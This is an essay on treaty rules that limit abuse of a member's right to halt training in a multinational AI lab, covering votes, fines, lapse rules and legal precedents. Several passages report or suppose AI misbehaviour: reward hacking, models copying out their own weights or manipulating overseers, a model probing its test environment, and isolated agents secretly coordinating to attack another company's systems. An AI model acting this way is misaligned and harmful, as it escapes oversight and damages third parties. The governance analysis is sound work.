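# Designs that limit abuse of unilateral halt rights in a shared AI lab

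## The shared AI lab, the right to halt it, and how that right can be misused

A shared AI lab is one that several states own and govern together to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The states with a seat on its governing board are its members. CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus are precedents. In both, countries pooled money for something that none of them could easily have built alone. Safety is another reason to share an AI lab, because one government will find it harder to use the lab for its own ends if others sit on the board, and a lab without close rivals is freer to slow down when something looks wrong.

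No shared AI lab of this kind exists yet. The closest example is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) announces an open, non-profit research lab with more than €1 billion in initial funding, including €800 million from private partners over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million hours of chip time a year, about what 11,400 chips provide running continuously. EFAI's legal entity still needs approval, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of operations.

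Researchers have proposed more ambitious versions. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one international facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI and methods to abort training at signs of danger, but leaves open who would give the order. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a US-led public-private partnership among allies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their resources without the United States or China.

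### "Intelsat for AGI"

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative note from the research group Forethought with a draft treaty attached, sets out the most concrete plan. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Nine states would found the lab. Five of them (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips.

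Votes follow equity. The US holds 52% and the other eight founders hold 15% between them. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing, chiefly those that agree not to train frontier models themselves. Later investors can buy the remaining 23%, although companies get no vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US can make them alone. Major decisions, which include deploying a model, releasing its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and amending the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The draft treaty keeps only the requirement for two-thirds of the votes. Together, the nine founders have 67% of the votes, just enough to meet that requirement.

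Stopping a training run is not on the draft treaty's list of major decisions, so on a plain reading it needs only a simple majority, which Washington controls. The draft also calls for a "responsible scaling policy", which needs a two-thirds vote, and members could use it to set conditions for stopping in advance.

The leadership of every founding member, however, has access to kill switches in the plan's data centres. Forethought proposes the switches to guard against US defection, for instance if the US took full control of the data centres after creating AGI. A switch that needed American consent would not serve this purpose, so each founder presumably has to be able to use it alone. Unlocking the encrypted weights, by contrast, would take six founders. Neither the note nor the draft treaty sets rules on misuse of the switches, including which reasons justify a shutdown, how long it may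 last and who may end it.

The original Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications system, had a rule against endless obstruction. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the voting rules under the 1964 interim agreements. The US began with 60.1% of the votes, and fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5%, which required at least some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch for 60 days, but could not block it after that if all three sided with the US.

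### What a halt does and what it costs

In a training run, thousands of chips process data for weeks or months and adjust the model's weights step by step. At intervals, the software saves the weights and the state of the process. A halt is an order that suspends the run and leaves this saved state intact, so the lab can resume from the last save and lose only the work done since then. A halt is therefore far milder than deleting a model, and milder than a kill switch that shuts down a whole data centre.

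Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes pausing a single training run as technically simple and expects the delay to come from getting permission. Her safety rules are for a project under the US government alone. Developers already interrupt their own training. The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, reports that Anthropic rolled back one model's training in February after finding reward hacking, where a model games the scoring of its tasks, and froze some of its training environments in April. Anthropic disclosed both only in August.

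The idle cost is what the lab loses for each day a run is suspended. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading computing cluster will cost $10.8 billion in 2027 and $20.6 billion in 2028, and that the leading training run will cost $2.8 billion and $6.6 billion in those years. If the 2027 cluster has a useful life of four years, each idle day wastes about $7.4 million of hardware, not counting salaries and other running costs. The lab can reduce the loss by giving the chips other work, such as smaller experiments, so $7.4 million is closer to an upper estimate of the hardware loss than to a forecast.

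The member that causes that loss bears little of it. In the Forethought plan, the eight smaller founders own a little under 2% each on average. One of them could idle the whole cluster and pay only about $140,000 a day of the cost, while its partners paid the rest.

Lost time may matter more than lost money. Forethought wants the lab to be well ahead of its competitors so that it can pause, and considers pausing for even a few months at a time hugely valuable. A halt for a bad reason uses up some of that lead, leaving less for when the lab has a good reason to pause.

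### Why give the right to one member

A unilateral halt right lets one member order a halt without the others' consent. The main reason for it is speed, since nine governments will not convene, read the evidence and vote within hours. Models can become dangerous before training ends. Hastings-Woodhouse says they could copy their own weights out of the lab or manipulate the people who oversee them. She considers runaway improvement within hours or minutes speculative but not thoroughly rebutted.

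An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how quickly a run may need to be halted, though it happened in a test, not a training run. Perez recounts that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The incident supports fast halts only up to a point, because nobody can halt a run before knowing which run is the problem.

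The other reason for the right is to protect members from a majority that wants to go on. In the Forethought plan, the eight smaller founders could all believe a run to be dangerous and still lose the vote by 52 to 15. If they were right, the result would be a missed halt, meaning a dangerous run that nobody stops although a member had reason to. But the right fits poorly with the rest of the plan. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the plan is meant to be feasible because other countries influence only a few decisions while the US runs things day to day. A power to stop the work at any time is a large exception to that. Other drafts do include single-member powers. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, the US and China could each veto decisions of a joint technical body.

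### Pretexts and honest mistakes

A pretextual halt is one that a member justifies on safety grounds but wants for another reason. The most obvious reason is to delay the shared lab. If a member's national AI programme is four months behind the lab, each week of halt narrows the gap, even if the member eventually loses the argument about the evidence. Forethought's rules require members to give up frontier training outside the project. This weakens the motive but does not remove it, because a member may be preparing to leave or may have firms that sell products just below the frontier.

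Members can also use halts as leverage over revenue shares or seats. A foreseeable occasion is the negotiation of permanent terms. Forethought's treaty is interim, and its members must agree on permanent terms within five years of the arrival of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. Intelsat also replaced interim terms with permanent ones, in talks that began in 1969 and ended with the American vote capped at 40%. A member that can halt the lab during such talks may win concessions by hinting at a halt, without ever ordering one.

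A government could also use a halt to retaliate in an unrelated dispute. If it is angry about tariffs or sanctions, a halt lets it hurt the other side with little harm to itself. States already think about AI in these terms. Forethought lists threats to withhold chips and chipmaking machines among the ways allies might press the US to join at all. An exporting country that carried out such a threat would lose a good deal of trade, while in a halt it would bear only a small share of the loss from idle hardware.

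An honest halt is one that a member calls because it believes the run is dangerous, whether or not that belief is correct. Suppose a member's scientists see a model's score on a hacking test jump overnight. They order a halt and find two days later that the answers had leaked into the training data. The run was harmless and the halt cost some $15 million, but the member used its halt right as intended, because nobody could have told the leak from a real jump in ability on the first morning. Conversely, a member that calls a halt for an ulterior motive may point to a danger that turns out to be real.

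Whether a halt was correct is therefore a poor guide to whether it was honest, and a rule that punishes every false alarm will mostly punish members who meant well. The chilling effect is the loss of honest halts caused by rules against pretextual ones. Motives will also often be mixed. A government that is truly worried about a run may worry a little more readily when its own programme is behind, and it may not know which concern decided the matter.

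Hastings-Woodhouse addresses a smaller version of this problem. She would let any staff member halt a run immediately, but she concedes that someone might use safety as a cover for sabotage, so she would require senior approval for pauses longer than an hour. That works inside one government, where everyone answers to the same superior. Members of a shared lab have no superior, so the other owners would have to review a halt, and they lose money while it lasts.

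### Stop powers in existing law

Drafters have few existing rules to copy. Perez examined forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures on generative and human-like AI services, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on AI. Three (the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law) provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four cover only a service or its use.

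None of this applies well to a training run inside a lab, which has no product or users yet. A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down training itself, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have undertaken to delay or withhold development or deployment in some circumstances, but these commitments are not legally binding. Perez also found no instrument that fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume, and a dispute between members would be about the last of these.

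### The course of a halt

Suppose scientists posted to the lab by one member country notice the model in training probing the limits of its test environment, and their government orders a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes cutting data centres off from outside networks, which rules out a remote switch. Even an order from the US President would therefore have to be carried out by one designated staff member. A shared lab with the same security would need such a person at each site, and its treaty would have to specify whether that person may refuse.

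Some limits apply when a member orders a halt. A halt budget gives each member a fixed number of halts in a period. A bond requires the halting member to deposit money, which it loses if the halt is later found abusive. A re-issue bar forbids a second halt on the same facts after the first has expired. None of these requires anyone to judge the evidence on the spot, so they need not delay the order.

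Next, the other members and the lab receive notice, and all later deadlines run from it. The halting member then files its risk justification, a written statement of the danger and the evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a report within the hour for her single-government scheme. A state may need longer, particularly if the evidence comes from its intelligence services. Some states will prefer to disclose nothing specific, as the US government did when its June 2026 order led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

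A technical panel of independent experts assesses whether the evidence supports a halt. The members can appoint a standing panel in advance or an ad hoc panel for a single case. An ad hoc panel starts late because the members must first agree on who sits on it. Both kinds can judge whether the model's behaviour was alarming, but they are not well placed to judge why a government acted.

Under a lapse rule, the halt ends automatically at a set time unless a larger group of members upholds it in a confirmation vote. If the members cannot agree, the run restarts, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse would keep it stopped until the technical teams have presented the board with a case that resuming is safe. The weighting of votes matters as much as this default. If members vote by equity, as in the Forethought plan, and a simple majority decides, any halt that the US opposes will fail its first confirmation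 vote.

An audit can follow weeks or months later, with the full logs and without the pressure of a stopped run. Legal tests for abuse belong at this stage because only then is there time to examine the member's purpose. Auditors can ask what else the member was negotiating the week of the halt, whether its own programme gained from the delay, and whether it dropped its safety concern once it had got something in return. If they find abuse, the member can lose its bond or some of its future halts, but the lab does not recover the lost weeks.

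## What a limit on halts must achieve, in numbers

Rules that deter pretextual halts can also lead to more missed halts, through the chilling effect. A small decision model shows how far a time limit and a penalty can reduce pretextual halts without adding many missed ones. All of the model's numbers are invented to show how the parts fit together and are not estimates.

### The model

Each member compares what it would gain from a halt, which depends on its motive, with what the halt would cost it. That cost is the member's share of the idle cost plus the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

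- An honest member halts if (probability of danger) × (its own loss from a dangerous run) > (its share of the idle cost) + (its expected penalty).
- A pretextual member halts if (its gain from delay) > (its share of the idle cost) + (its expected penalty).

Suppose nine members split an idle cost of $10 million a day equally, about $1.1 million each. One member wants to slow the lab down and values each day of delay at $3 million. A dangerous run would cost an honest member $2 billion if nobody stopped it. A member pays a $50 million fine if reviewers later decide that it abused the right to halt. Reviewers find abuse in 60% of pretextual halts and 10% of honest ones, so the expected penalty is $30 million for a pretextual halt and $5 million for an honest one.

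The idle cost for a leading cluster in 2027 is a little above the $7.4 million a day of wasted hardware calculated earlier, but it could be much higher. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rent for one data centre as $1.25 billion a month, or about $41 million a day.

### What the example gives

If a halt can last 30 days, the member halting on a pretext gains $90 million from the delay. Its share of the idle cost is $33.3 million and it expects to pay $30 million in fines, so it comes out $26.7 million ahead. If a halt can last only 7 days, the member gains $21 million and its share of the idle cost is $7.8 million. It would still come out $13.2 million ahead without a fine, but with the same expected fine it would expect to lose $16.8 million, so it has no reason to halt.

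The honest member faces the same $7.8 million for a 7-day halt, plus an expected penalty of $5 million. Against a possible loss of $2 billion, it halts once it puts the probability of danger above about 0.64%. If the lab replaced the fine with a flat $30 million fee for any halt, whatever the motive, the pretextual member would be exactly as badly off, but the honest member would wait until that probability exceeded about 1.9%.

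| Longest halt and penalty | Pretextual member's expected result | Danger at which an honest member halts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days, no penalty | +$13.2m | 0.39% |
| 7 days, $50m fine for abuse | −$16.8m | 0.64% |
| 7 days, $30m flat fee | −$16.8m | 1.9% |
| 30 days, no penalty | +$56.7m | 1.7% |
| 30 days, $50m fine for abuse | +$26.7m | 1.9% |
| 30 days, $30m flat fee | +$26.7m | 3.2% |

For comparison, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap each frontier company's existential risk at a level such as 1% a month. In the example, a member facing the fine would act on a danger below 1%, while a member facing the flat fee would ignore a danger of nearly 2%. The comparison is loose, because an existential catastrophe would cost any member far more than $2 billion.

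### Why a time limit needs a penalty

No time limit by itself deters pretextual halts here. Each day of delay earns the pretextual member $1.9 million after its share of the idle cost, so even a one-day halt is profitable. A fine changes this because it is the same however long the halt lasts. If the expected fine is $30 million, the member needs about 16 days of delay to earn it back, so under any shorter limit it would expect to lose money.

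Without a short limit on halts, a fine would have to exceed $94 million to deter a pretextual 30-day halt in the example. An honest member facing that fine and a month of idle chips would wait to halt until the danger reached about 2.1%. Shortening the halt from 30 days to 7 reduces both the pretextual member's gain and the cost of an honest halt. The limit must apply to the whole interruption, because a member that can order a new 7-day halt every week without a further penalty can still stop work for 30 days.

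A member's real reason for a halt is private, and trade law has a close parallel. Many trade agreements contain an escape clause, which lets a government temporarily suspend a promise, for instance when imports are hurting one of its industries. In *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Bagwell and Staiger (2005) model governments that each know privately how much pressure they face at home. Any of them can claim to be under enough pressure to qualify, so if using the clause carries no penalty, they all use it all the time and the promise becomes worthless. Bagwell and Staiger show that requiring a payment to the trading partner or a waiting period before the next use can prevent this.

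The burden on a member that calls a halt also has an upper limit. In Rosendorff and Milner's *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), states that face a severe shock abandon the whole agreement if the escape clause is too burdensome to use. A frightened member of a shared AI lab might likewise leave, or use a kill switch on the data centre instead of a halt.

If members split the idle cost in proportion to their equity in the Forethought plan, each of the eight smaller founders would pay about $190,000 a day on average. A pretextual halt would then become profitable after about 11 days instead of 16. The US, paying 52%, would lose $5.2 million a day and would not halt for a gain of $3 million even without a fine. The same cost would also deter an honest US government from ordering a 7-day halt until the danger reached about 2.1%, while a smaller founder would act at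 about 0.3%.

### What the accuracy of review is worth

The fine and the flat fee deter the pretextual member equally. The threshold is lower under the fine, at 0.64% rather than 1.9%, only because reviewers can distinguish pretextual halts from honest ones. They are six times as likely to find abuse in a pretextual halt, so the honest member's expected fine is one sixth of the pretextual member's. If reviewers wrongly found abuse in 30% of honest halts instead of 10%, the threshold would rise to about 1.1%. If they could not tell the two apart, the fine would have the same effect as the fee.

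*Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* (Kaplow, 2011) gives a general theory of how much proof courts should require. Requiring less proof deters more harmful acts but also discourages more good ones. The best standard depends on how much harm the bad acts do, how much people lose by giving up the good ones, how common the opportunities for each are, and how many people are close to changing their minds about whether to act. The usual test, whether guilt is more likely than not, leaves out most of these factors and gives the best result only by chance.

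The same factors apply to the shared lab, where a pretextual 7-day halt costs the nine members $70 million in idle chips. If a run has a 1% chance of costing each of them $2 billion, letting it continue exposes them to an expected loss of $180 million, $110 million more than a halt would have cost. An honest member would stop this run under the fine but not under the flat fee. Assuming every honest concern were of this size, the flat fee would be better than no penalty only if opportunities for pretext were more than about one and a half times as common as honest concerns.

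Kaplow also finds that larger sanctions can protect the innocent, because they allow a court to demand stronger proof. Suppose the lab raised the fine to $75 million and its reviewers demanded stronger proof, so that they found abuse in only 40% of pretextual halts and 2% of honest ones. The pretextual member would still expect to pay $30 million, but the honest member would expect to pay only $1.5 million and would halt at 0.46%. This result depends on the model's assumption that members care only about averages. A real government might fear a 2% risk of a public finding of bad faith much more than an expected fine of $1.5 million. Evidence on how people use safety stops can help show whether such fears matter in practice.

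Penalties of this size discourage some halts more than others. A government would pay the flat fee to prevent a catastrophe that would cost it $1 trillion, even if the probability were only 0.004%. The fee mainly discourages halts over moderate dangers, such as a model that might help criminals break into banks. Stopping early in those cases may teach the lab the most about its safety methods, because the danger is real and the lab can still recover from a mistake.

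### Losses that fall on everyone else

The honest member in the model counts only its own $2 billion. This would do no harm, even without a penalty, if the nine members bore all the damage equally. Each would weigh a ninth of the loss against a ninth of the idle cost, and halt at the level that was best for the group. But a dangerous model could also harm countries that have no seat on the board. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats losing control of a superintelligent system as a shared harm because it would threaten the developer and its rival alike. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same problem among companies, which may invest too little in preventing harm to others.

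Suppose the damage to the whole world would be $200 billion. A 7-day halt costs $70 million, so for the world it is worth ordering once the danger reaches 0.035%. Even with no penalty, the honest member doesn't order a halt until the danger reaches 0.39%, eleven times that level. The fine raises this to about eighteen times and the flat fee to 54 times. There would therefore be too few halts even if drafters set penalties that left honest members' behavior unchanged.

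### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a halt removes the danger, but in reality the lab has to find and fix the fault during the halt. If a 7-day halt gives it only a 50% chance of doing so, the honest member's threshold under the fine doubles to about 1.3%. This is the main argument against very short limits. Gan separates the danger of running an existing model from the danger of training a stronger one, and a pause stops only the second. If the lab learns nothing during the halt, it faces the same danger when training resumes.

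The idle cost also leaves out the lead that the lab loses to outsiders. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because the rival gets most of its early progress from the leader's ideas and gains less from them as the gap closes. A one-week halt would use little of those 12 months, but nine members using 30 days each would take up about three quarters of them.

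Members can also misjudge the danger, and the more members there are, the more likely one is to stop a safe run. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this happens even when everyone is acting for the common good. If each of nine members has a 2% chance of wrongly seeing danger in a run, and their errors are independent, there is about a 17% chance that at least one will do so. Members who look at the same test results tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the figure. Bostrom and colleagues advise anyone who can block a project alone to consider what it would mean if they were the most pessimistic person in the group. A modest penalty also makes members more cautious about halting, so not every halt it discourages is a loss.

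The probabilities are less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Hastings-Woodhouse notes extreme disagreement among experts and professional forecasters about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and no government could reliably tell a danger of 0.64% from one of 1.9%. The thresholds are better understood as a measure of how worried a government must be before it acts.

Reputation and retaliation could strengthen or weaken every result. A member known for false alarms may find that nobody believes its next warning, which would discourage pretext even without a treaty penalty. But in Rosendorff and Milner's model, a state that accepts the penalty for escape keeps its good name, and its partners tolerate the escape because they may want the same freedom later. If members come to see a fine as a fee for halting, it could therefore make pretext more respectable. Partners might also retaliate against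 an honest halt through trade or aid, and a small member would have more to fear from that than from a $50 million fine. Each worried member also has a reason to wait for another to go first, because a halt protects all nine but only the member that orders it is penalized.

Finally, the model treats each member as either honest or pretextual, but a real member can be both. Suppose a member would gain $21 million from a week's delay and also sees a 0.5% chance of danger, which makes a halt worth another $10 million to it, or $31 million in total. It will order the halt if it expects reviewers to treat it as honest, because the halt then costs it $12.8 million, but not if it expects them to treat it as pretextual, because the cost is then $37.8 million. *The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions* (2022) proposes judging mixed cases in trade law by the predominant motive. Under that test this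 halt would probably count as abuse, since the member values the delay more than twice as much as the safety. Yet a member with no interest in delay and no penalty to fear would have ordered the same halt, because 0.5% is above its threshold of 0.39%.

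## Halts that lapse unless a larger vote confirms them

If a 7-day halt lapses by default, the run restarts on the eighth day unless a vote confirms the halt. Drafters have to choose how long the first halt lasts, who votes on confirming it, and how many votes are needed. They must also decide whether the halting member's own vote counts, how to treat members who don't vote, and when a member may halt the same run again.

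### Which side has to find the votes

The default is what happens when a vote produces no decision, and it determines who has to gather votes. The halting member has to gather them if halts lapse by default, while the members who want to resume training have to if halts continue.

If nine members have one vote each and a simple majority decides, it does not matter whether halts lapse or continue by default as long as everyone votes, because one side always has at least five votes. The default matters when a decision takes more than a simple majority or when some members do not vote. If a decision takes six votes, for example, four members can restart the run by refusing to confirm a halt that lapses by default, or keep the lab idle indefinitely by refusing to lift one that continues by default.

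A government may miss a vote because its ministers disagree, or abstain to avoid offending either side. If confirmation requires a fixed number of votes, each absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against the halt. If it requires a majority of those voting, absences and abstentions count for neither side, but a handful of members can decide the outcome when turnout is low.

Excluding the halting member from the confirmation vote has the same effect as raising the threshold by one. Under a 5-of-9 rule, a member whose own vote counts needs four others to agree. If its vote does not count and the threshold stays at five, it needs five others, as it would under a 6-of-9 rule that counted its vote. A treaty could avoid a dispute over whether the member votes by stating how many other members must agree.

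### A worked example with nine members

Suppose each of the other eight members would confirm an honest halt with probability 0.7 and a pretextual one with probability 0.2. These numbers are again invented. The members decide independently, and the halting member's own vote counts, so a 5-of-9 rule requires at least four of the other eight. If p is the chance that any one of them confirms, the chance that the halt continues is

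P = Σ C(8, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(8 − k), summed from k = 4 to k = 8,

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of eight. Other thresholds change only the starting value of k.

| Votes needed, including the halting member's | Honest halts that continue | Pretextual halts that continue |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 9 | 99% | 20% |
| 5 of 9 | 94% | 6% |
| 6 of 9 | 81% | 1% |
| 7 of 9 | 55% | 0.1% |

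Raising the threshold from five votes to six ends about 5 more of every 100 pretextual halts, but also about 14 more of every 100 honest ones. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the sixth vote is worth requiring only if pretextual halts are at least about three times as common as honest ones. Ending an honest halt could easily do more harm than wasting some weeks on a pretextual one, which weakens the case for a sixth vote. The 4-of-9 row also describes a halt that continues by default and takes six votes to lift.

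How missing votes are counted can change these results as much as the threshold does. Suppose each of the eight members fails to vote a fifth of the time. The 5-of-9 rule then keeps 76% of honest halts and 3% of pretextual ones if missing votes count against the halt, compared with 98% and 32% if they count in favour.

A halt stays in force for its first few days whatever the confirmation threshold, so a lapse rule still needs a penalty or a limit on the number of halts to deter a member that only wants a week of delay.

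### Votes that move together

The percentages above depend on eight governments judging independently, but real governments share intelligence, read the same test results and follow their allies. Suppose four of the eight always vote together, with the same probabilities as before. The 5-of-9 rule then keeps only 77% of honest halts and 20% of pretextual ones. Requiring a sixth vote keeps 69% and 12%, so it helps less than it did with independent votes. If all eight vote together, the lab in effect has one judge, and the results are 70% and 20% at any threshold.

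Blocs with fixed loyalties do more damage. If three members always support the halting member, that member needs only one more vote under the 5-of-9 rule, and 67% of its pretextual halts continue. The earlier decision model gives the expected payoffs for a 14-day halt that a vote can extend to 30 days, with a $50 million fine for abuse. A member halting on a pretext would expect to lose about $1.9 million if the other members vote independently, but to gain about $17 million if it has three loyal allies.

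One remedy is to require votes from more than one camp. Intelsat's interim rules required this for important decisions. A shared lab could require at least one confirming vote from a member that is not a usual ally of the one calling the halt, but members would have to agree in advance on who counts as an ally.

### Time limits that wore away

US securities law lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, suspend trading in a share for up to ten days without notice or a hearing. In April 1975 the SEC suspended trading in Canadian Javelin because it suspected someone was manipulating the company's shares. It kept trading closed until May 1976 by issuing 37 ten-day orders in a row. An earlier series of orders against the same company had also lasted more than a year.

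Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 of the shares, challenged the orders and argued the case himself. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the SEC. The SEC had argued that the ten-day limit applied to each order separately, and that it could keep extending a suspension as long as it reconsidered the need every ten days. The majority held that ten days was the maximum for any single set of circumstances. The SEC had followed its reading since 1944, and a Senate committee had accepted it in 1963. Justice Brennan noted in a separate opinion that one suspension had lasted 13 years.

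The National Emergencies Act of 1976 has a similar weakness. A national emergency in the US ends after a year unless the president renews it, but the president can do so just by sending a notice to Congress and publishing it in the Federal Register. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran, declared in November 1979, every year for more than four decades.

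In both cases, whoever issued the order could also renew it. A confirmation vote prevents this only if the halting member cannot win the vote alone. If members of the Forethought lab confirmed halts by a simple majority of equity, the US could renew its own halts indefinitely with its 52% share.

### What counts as the same facts

A re-issue bar turns the rule from Sloan into a treaty term, but it is hard to decide which facts count as the same. The SEC told the U.S. Supreme Court that it had three separate reasons for the second series of orders: suspected manipulation, a change of management and missing reports. The Court replied that even with three reasons, 34 orders would lack a separate reason. It also doubted that the change of management was a separate reason, since the change was suspicious only because of the suspected manipulation. The SEC could still act again if it discovered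 a second, unrelated scheme.

This kind of argument is easier to make about a training run than about a share, because the model changes with every step. A member could present each week's saved version as a new model and its test scores as new facts. Drafters could prevent this by allowing a second halt only on evidence the member did not have during the first. A sharply higher test score would qualify, but the same score on a newer version would not.

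The bar also has to bind the other members. Otherwise, nine members could take turns halting the run for 7 days each over one test result, and stop work for 63 days. But a member that wants training to continue could exploit a bar that binds everyone. It could call an early halt on weak evidence, argue for it badly and let it lapse, leaving the others unable to act on the same danger. To prevent this, a treaty could let three members acting together halt the run again on the old evidence.

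Short orders also usually end before anyone can review them. Trading in Canadian Javelin had resumed by the time the courts ruled for Sloan, and courts normally do not decide disputes that are already over. The justices decided this one anyway, because the SEC might do the same thing again and its orders would always expire before a court could examine them. A shared lab's treaty should likewise let reviewers examine a halt after it has lapsed, or most pretextual halts would escape review.

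### Restraining orders and rising majorities

American courts also issue emergency orders before hearing both sides. Under Rule 65(b) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, a temporary restraining order issued without notice to the other party lasts at most 14 days. The court can extend it for the same period if there is good cause and must record its reasons, but a longer extension requires the other party's consent. The court must hold a hearing as early as possible, and must end the order if the party that obtained it does not pursue its case there. The other party can ask the court to end the order sooner, on two days' notice. The party that wants the order usually has to post security, much like a bond in a shared lab.

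Such an order ends without anyone having to act. In *Granny Goose Foods v. Teamsters* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a union was in contempt for disobeying a restraining order, and found that the order had expired long before the alleged contempt. The time limit it applied was then 10 days, or 20 with good cause. Automatic expiry would matter in a shared lab because the staff member who stopped the run would otherwise have to wait for someone to order a restart, and members could argue about who had the authority to do so.

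Most of Rule 65(b) would carry over to a halt. The halting member would have to present its evidence at an early meeting or lose the halt, and the others could call a vote before the seventh day if the alarm proved false, as with the leaked test answers. But unlike a judge extending a restraining order, every member voting on a halt has a stake in the outcome, because each pays part of the idle cost and some may want to win a race.

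In a 2004 article in The American Prospect, Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed a stricter way to end emergency powers. A president could declare an emergency alone for only a week or two while Congress considers it. A majority of both houses could then continue it for two months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. Ackerman says he has no stake in the exact numbers. He wants emergency powers to end within a fairly short time, except after the worst attacks.

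With nine members, Ackerman's steps would require five votes, then six, seven and eight. In the worked example, only 26% of honest halts would get eight votes. Raising the threshold over time may be right for emergency powers, where public fear fades and the harm to people in detention grows. A suspended model does not become safer with time, because its saved state does not change. But if investigators have searched for months without finding a fault, the danger is less likely to be real, which is a reason to require more votes. A shared lab could raise the threshold only after the halting member and its experts have had full access to the model and its logs.

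### Opposite defaults in use

The UN sanctions on Iran had a default that favoured whoever acted first. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. All 15 members of the Security Council, including Russia and China, endorsed the agreement (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). A provision known as the snapback allowed a participant to complain that Iran was breaking its commitments. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to continue the relief, according to a later United Nations summary.

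France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback in August 2025. Continuing the sanctions relief required nine votes in the Security Council, but a resolution to do so got only four on 19 September (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). A second attempt a week later also got four votes, with nine against and two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The sanctions returned on 27 September. Even with nine votes, the resolution could have failed, because France and the United Kingdom could have vetoed it to protect their own complaint.

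The sanctions had gone ahead a year earlier because only four Council members voted to stop them. The experts who were supposed to monitor the sanctions faced the opposite default, since their mandate would end in September 2026 unless the Council renewed it. Eleven members voted to renew it, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The Council had never approved the panel's nominees. A shared lab could make the same mistake if a halt continued by default but its investigators needed a new vote to start work.

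The snapback did not settle whether the complaint was valid. Russia argued before the first vote that there were no legal, political or procedural grounds for it (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A year later, it maintained that the resolution behind the sanctions had expired in October 2025 (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). Members of a shared lab could also dispute whether a halt notice met the treaty's conditions. The treaty should keep the run stopped during the dispute but should not extend the deadline for the confirmation vote.

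The EU AI Act also favours a country that acts alone, though it covers products on the market, not training. If a national authority finds that an AI system breaks the rules and the company does not fix the problem, the authority can restrict or withdraw the system in its own country. It must then notify the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must act too. If someone objects, the Commission decides within six months of the notification. For violations of the act's outright bans, these periods are 30 and 60 days.

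Under this rule, the restriction stays in force if no one objects. This is easier to accept for a product, because the company can keep selling its other products while it waits. If a halt cost a shared lab $10 million a day, three months without an objection would cost it about $900 million. A lab that wanted the European default would therefore need a much shorter period for objections.

Both defaults appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that would ban large training runs. The treaty's technical body can propose changes to the limits on training, computing clusters and research, and its head can put a change into effect immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council, initially the US and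 China, approves it. Either country can refuse approval.

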